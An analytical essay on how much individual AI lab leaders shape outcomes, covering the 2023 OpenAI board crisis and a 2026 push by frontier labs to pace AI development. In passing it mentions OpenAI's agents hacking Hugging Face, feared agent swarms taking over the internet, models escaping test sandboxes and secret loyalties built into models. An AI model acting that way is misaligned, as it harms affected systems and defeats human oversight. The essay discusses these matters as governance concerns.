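The four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman had the legal right to do so, but within three days they had appointed two interim chief executives and lost the support of almost the whole company. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed it too. When Altman returned, three of the four left the board.

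The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because Microsoft already had hosting rights and a licence to OpenAI's technology, and lacked only the people. If the directors had refused to give in, much of the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft after some months of disruption, without the nonprofit in charge. The directors could have changed who owned the technology, in a way they would not have liked, but they had little power over when it arrived.

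How much influence Altman himself had is less clear from the crisis. He was evidently hard to replace that week, but employees also had money at stake, because the company had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Many also thought the board had explained itself badly. We can't tell from the letter how many would have followed Altman to Microsoft if the sale had been safe and the board had explained its reasons better.

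Anthropic's founders have since written a similar balance of power into their company's rules, which let founders and employees together overrule the trust. But employees may lose that leverage. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI researchers could form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They add that researchers would have to act soon, because most of their influence will disappear once AI can do their jobs. If AI had been doing most of OpenAI's research in 2023, a mass resignation would have hurt the company much less, and the directors might have won. Automation would therefore shift power from staff to whoever legally controls the models and chips, which is the best reason to expect individual decision-makers to matter more in future than they have so far.

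### Competition and slow institutions

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), explains why powerful individuals might still make little difference in the long run. States and companies compete, and those that adopt technologies that bring wealth or military strength tend to displace the others or force them to do the same. Individuals can make real choices along the way, but over large areas and long periods, the states and companies that survive are the ones that adopted these technologies. For example, Japan's rulers were able to restrict foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades, Japan had built a modern army and industry.

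How quickly selection works depends on how much faster an advantage makes a lab grow. Suppose two labs start at the same size, and the careful one doubles every year while the careless one triples. After one year the careful lab has 40% of their combined size, and after five years it has 12%. If the decisions that matter all fall within a year or so, competition may not have time to remove the careful lab. That seems to favour MacAskill and Moorhouse over Dafoe, unless fast-improving AI also makes the careless lab pull ahead faster, in which case five years of selection could fit into six months.

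Anthropic's filing supports Dafoe's argument. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company told investors that its core plan is to automate AI research, that it will lose to rivals if it fails, and that it will not slow down alone. Companies exaggerate risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the seven people who hold a majority of the votes have still described their most important decision as one their competitors have largely made for them. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing also shows $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. A lab that stopped selling better models would struggle to cover them.

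Dave Karpf, a professor of media and public affairs at George Washington University, makes the point more bluntly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), arguing that profit determines how new technologies develop. He thinks Amodei's concern about AI is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf thinks this can change because regulation affects what is profitable, so he would rather have governments set the incentives than rely on the good intentions of chief executives.

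The Pentagon dispute is evidence on the other side. Amodei refused terms that other labs accepted, and Anthropic estimated the cost in billions of dollars. He kept his position, and nine months later the company had the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's general index. Even with strong competitors, a rich, fast-growing company can afford some unprofitable decisions, at least for a few years.

Others doubt that the labs' decisions set the pace at all. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In one of their examples, AI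 may speed up drug discovery, but patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless somebody changes how drugs are tested.

Much of the influence over AI's effects may belong to regulators, hospitals, courts and employers. A drug regulator that learned to run trials in half the time might do more for patients than a lab that built a better model five months early. Such institutions can also be hard to replace. For example, a country usually has only one drug regulator.

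Kapoor and colleagues also question the premise that AI is about to automate research. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents wrote. This result can be consistent with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work in August, because leading supervised projects inside a lab is easier than producing a publishable paper alone. Better models have come out since the tests, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them.

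Their argument is strongest for benefits that depend on willing adoption. A hacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures, and neither would the insiders Davidson and his co-authors fear. For such harms, institutions matter mainly as defenders, and the labs' decisions matter more when those institutions are slow.

### Few actors who think alike

Having few competitors gives each a better chance of being first, but influence also depends on how different the substitute would be. Suppose 50 labs are equally likely to be first, and one would build a system with a 5% risk of a serious accident while the others would build systems with a 15% risk. The careful lab lowers the overall risk by a fiftieth of ten percentage points, or 0.2 points. Now suppose there are only five labs, but they hire from the same pool and copy each other's safeguards, so the careful lab's risk is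 only half a point lower than the others'. Each lab is ten times as likely to be first, but the careful one lowers the overall risk by only 0.1 points.

The same applies to people within a lab. It isn't publicly known how Anthropic's seven founders would resolve a disagreement, but suppose they voted by majority. One founder's vote would decide the outcome only when the other six split three to three. If those six voted independently, this would happen 31% of the time if each were equally likely to vote either way, and 1.5% of the time if each had a 90% chance of choosing the same side. The founders started the company together because they agreed about AI, so they are probably closer to the second case on most questions, though one of them could still matter a great deal on the rare question that divides them.

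Having few decision-makers gives a leader unusual influence only if that leader wants to do something the likely substitute would not, and can do it without losing the staff, investors and suppliers the lab depends on. OpenAI's directors met only the first condition. Amodei met both when he refused the Pentagon, since his employees and most of his large partners stayed, but the Pentagon found other suppliers.

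Whether rivals can undo a decision therefore matters as much as who makes it. If a chief executive publishes the parameters of a dangerous model that nobody else would have released, or builds a secret loyalty into a model that an army then deploys, competitors can't reverse the decision. If the executive withholds a model, competitors can cancel most of the effect by releasing their own, unless the executive persuades them to withhold theirs too.

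## The 2026 attempt by leading labs to slow down together

In the second half of 2026, people at several frontier labs tried to get their companies to slow down together. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It opened with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The total had passed 1,200 by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and stood at 1,324 a few days later (Willison 2026).

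Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter in full. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress.

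The signatories didn't call for a slowdown yet, so people who thought it was too early for one could sign too. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, accused them of "softpedaling". He complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean hacking incidents, while many signatories meant extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but thought this was necessary to get so many people to sign.

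Anthropic's staff signed at a much higher rate than their rivals' staff. Andrew Trask counted signatures that evening and took staff numbers from LinkedIn, which include many people who don't build models:

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Senior people were more likely to sign than these percentages suggest. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, but Mowshowitz noted that Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

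Labs have often justified continuing by saying that their rivals would continue without them. The signatories started from the same premise but asked for an agreement. The premise is more convincing for long delays than for short ones, since OpenAI did not visibly lose its position after pausing for about 25 days in total that year. For long delays, the models support acting together. In the five-lab race, four labs leaving at once delayed success by four times the sum of the delays from each leaving alone.

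The statement also gives some evidence about how many competitors race only because they expect others to, which the laboratory games did not settle. Some senior people at the largest labs evidently think their companies are in that position. But signing required little of them, and a company that says it would slow down if everyone else did may later find reasons not to.

### Amodei's three steps

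On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for an immediate slowdown for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

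The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with the access of an employee. They would examine both how the lab trains its models and the finished products. Under the terms listed in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops, and can publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic can remove material only to protect security, legal or commercial interests, or other parties' secrets, and the evaluators can say publicly when a removal mattered. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. It comes first because a lab has little reason to trust a rival's promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

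Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei wanted regulation to cover every American frontier lab so that none would lose out by being careful. In the meantime, companies would set voluntary standards, and the government would mediate and grant an antitrust waiver. He preferred checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, if a model can break out of the isolated environments that developers commonly use for testing, its developer would need to get the model's alignment certified before releasing it.

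He thought limits on training compute would be easier to game. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, shares that worry about what he calls input limits. Kaplan's figures also support it, because public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have usually been too high, and a cap based on them might not have slowed Anthropic at all. Leicht thinks governments will need input limits, safety checkpoints and direct speed limits in sequence. He expects that if nobody works out the details soon, politicians will choose something cruder, such as shutting down a lab or two.

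Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with China. Amodei considered four possible agreements, from easiest to hardest:

- a ban on using AI for biological weapons, which he thought feasible
- testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War's SALT arms treaties, which he thought barely possible
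- a full pause, which he thought unlikely any time soon

### Who agreed

Altman replied the same day. He agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier, called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). By that night, Parekh reports, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also agreed. Hassabis already wanted a body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Altman's promise went beyond agreement in principle because outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept it.

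Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay came out. He sells chips to most of the companies in the race, so a slowdown could cost him a lot, though that doesn't make him wrong. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, thought rival labs rarely agreed on something so important, but warned that other forces were still pushing for speed.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the plan at first. Parekh writes that both governments handed responsibility for slowing down back to the companies, and in a later newsletter he writes that the US government called the slowdown a hoax. The Trump administration had long argued that international rules would put the US at a disadvantage against China.

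### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, whatever their motives. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

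Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let labs discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes another way to structure the talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

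The lawsuit makes it safer for a lab to slow down alone than to agree with its rivals to do so, but the plan depends on such an agreement. A law limiting the pace of development would avoid most of this problem, because companies could comply without making a deal with one another.

### The November essay

Amodei turned to legislation in his second essay, published on 30 November. Amodei proposes five principles, which according to Parekh would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

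| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block training or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one |
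| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety |

States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points.

Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. The company delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety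 and security, and it stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

A 14-day wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because the company can go on doing research with its older model. If the new model makes research *g* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets the company back by

*w*(1 − 1/*g*)

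days. If the new model speeds up research by half, a 14-day wait costs about five days, and the legal wait of 60 to 90 days would cost 20 to 30. For a company that produces such a model every three months, a 90-day wait would mean always doing its capability research with the previous generation.

The six-week delay in pretraining is probably the greater sacrifice of Anthropic's measures. In early December Anthropic had the highest-scoring public model, with a lead of roughly two and a half months by Epoch AI's figures. If progress is steady and that estimate is right, a six-week delay at Anthropic would hold back the frontier by six weeks, because no rival would reach the same level sooner. If OpenAI or Google has a better unreleased model, the delay may not hold back the frontier at all.

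### What had changed by December

The evaluators arrived within weeks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can also request delays in publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

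The American government changed its position as well. On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Nvidia agreed to auditors even though Huang opposed the slowdown. Neither deadline limits how fast a company can develop AI.

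Talks with China have produced less. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China's account was that both countries should keep AI under human control. As reported, neither summit produced any of the four agreements on Amodei's list.

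Progress showed no sign of slowing by early December. On 20 November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models that month. It was too early to expect a visible slowdown, because many of the models METR measured had been trained before September, and Anthropic's delay will show only in a model that comes out in 2027. If the full six-week delay carried through to that model, then at METR's rate the tasks it could complete at release would be about a quarter shorter than without the delay. A difference that small would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation between models.

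### Whether the plan protects the leaders

Critics had accused Amodei of self-interest even before the July statement. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argued that his warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Karpf wrote in September that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic. Critics could point to Amodei's own promise that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

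The speed limit on its own should help smaller rivals, though. Suppose the leaders and their followers both gain two index points a month, with the followers eight points behind. If the law slows only the leaders, to one and a half points a month, the followers catch up in 16 months, or later if they depend on copying the leaders. A company that only wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to ask for such a limit.

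Other parts of the plan do protect the leaders. Amodei wants a crackdown on distillation, which would make catching up more expensive, and a waiver that lets the largest companies confer. Checkpoints could be especially hard on open-weight developers, who can't recall a model after publishing it or stop users from removing its safeguards. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But a rule that no open-weight developer could satisfy would effectively ban at least the most capable ones.

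The slowdown may also suit the companies that asked for it. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. They would presumably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to ruin the company, so the rise weakens the claim that slowing down alone, even briefly, would do any lab too much harm.

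### Whether China would fill the gap

Amodei accepts that the size of America's lead limits how far democracies can slow down. He wants to preserve that lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft of models. He estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. Mowshowitz thinks that is enough time for reasonable precautions. Leicht expects Congress or the White House to become willing to restrain AI whether or not there is a deal with China.

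Such a lead easily allows for a six-week delay, but not for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, unless Chinese labs slow down as well. They might slow down somewhat even without a treaty because they would have less to copy, but nobody knows by how much, and the plan's larger benefits depend on this. Agreement with China, or much stronger controls on what Chinese labs can buy and copy, is therefore more central to the plan than its place as the last step suggests.

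### Whether companies should set their own limits

Karpf's more serious objection is that the industry would be policing itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as their Anthropic colleagues to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If the lab's backers paid them equally well, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, criticised Trump for saying no regulation was needed, but also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

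The November principles address part of Karpf's criticism. Under them, the law would require evaluators, and testers independent of the company could block a model. That is much closer to banking supervision than what Karpf criticised in September. For now, though, Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary, and the company could end it. His point about pay would also still hold if the law changed, because governments and nonprofits would struggle to match frontier labs' salaries.

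The July signatories had themselves asked the government to act. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should decide the pace. The companies were asking for rules that others could enforce, though it is still reasonable to distrust companies that help write their own rules.

### Whether one essay changed events

Amodei's essay came late in a series of similar statements:

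| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Lab employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 29 July | Altman says he has discussed the need to slow down with the White House |
| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI safety laws call the recent incidents a warning shot |
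| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree |
| 29 September | Trump and the companies sign the Accord |

This account of the June and July events comes mostly from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July statement. The lawmakers made their appeal in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Three days before the essay, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

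The wish to slow down predated Amodei's essay. Altman told Amodei's readers that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. OpenAI's accident probably persuaded more people than any argument did, including Altman, who said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". If Amodei had written nothing in September, somebody else would probably have made a similar appeal that autumn.

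The essay's effect on evaluators is easier to believe. Altman adopted the idea within hours and credited Amodei with it, and OpenAI had signed its agreements about two months later. METR had already investigated the Hugging Face incident in August, so some outside scrutiny would have come without the essay, though perhaps later and with less access. The Accord is harder to attribute to the essay. The White House moved from dismissal to signature in 17 days, but during that time it was also weighing the July incidents, pressure from Congress and a summit with Xi.

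This comparison covers only one essay. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to pause, and its staff supplied nearly half of the July signatures. Amodei and his company may therefore have influenced the movement as a whole more than its most publicised moment.

The November essay may make it easier to judge whether Amodei was replaceable, because Parekh knows of no other frontier lab chief executive who had proposed a government speed limit on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. If rivals adopt their own waiting period in 2027, it will be much harder to argue that they would have done so without Amodei.
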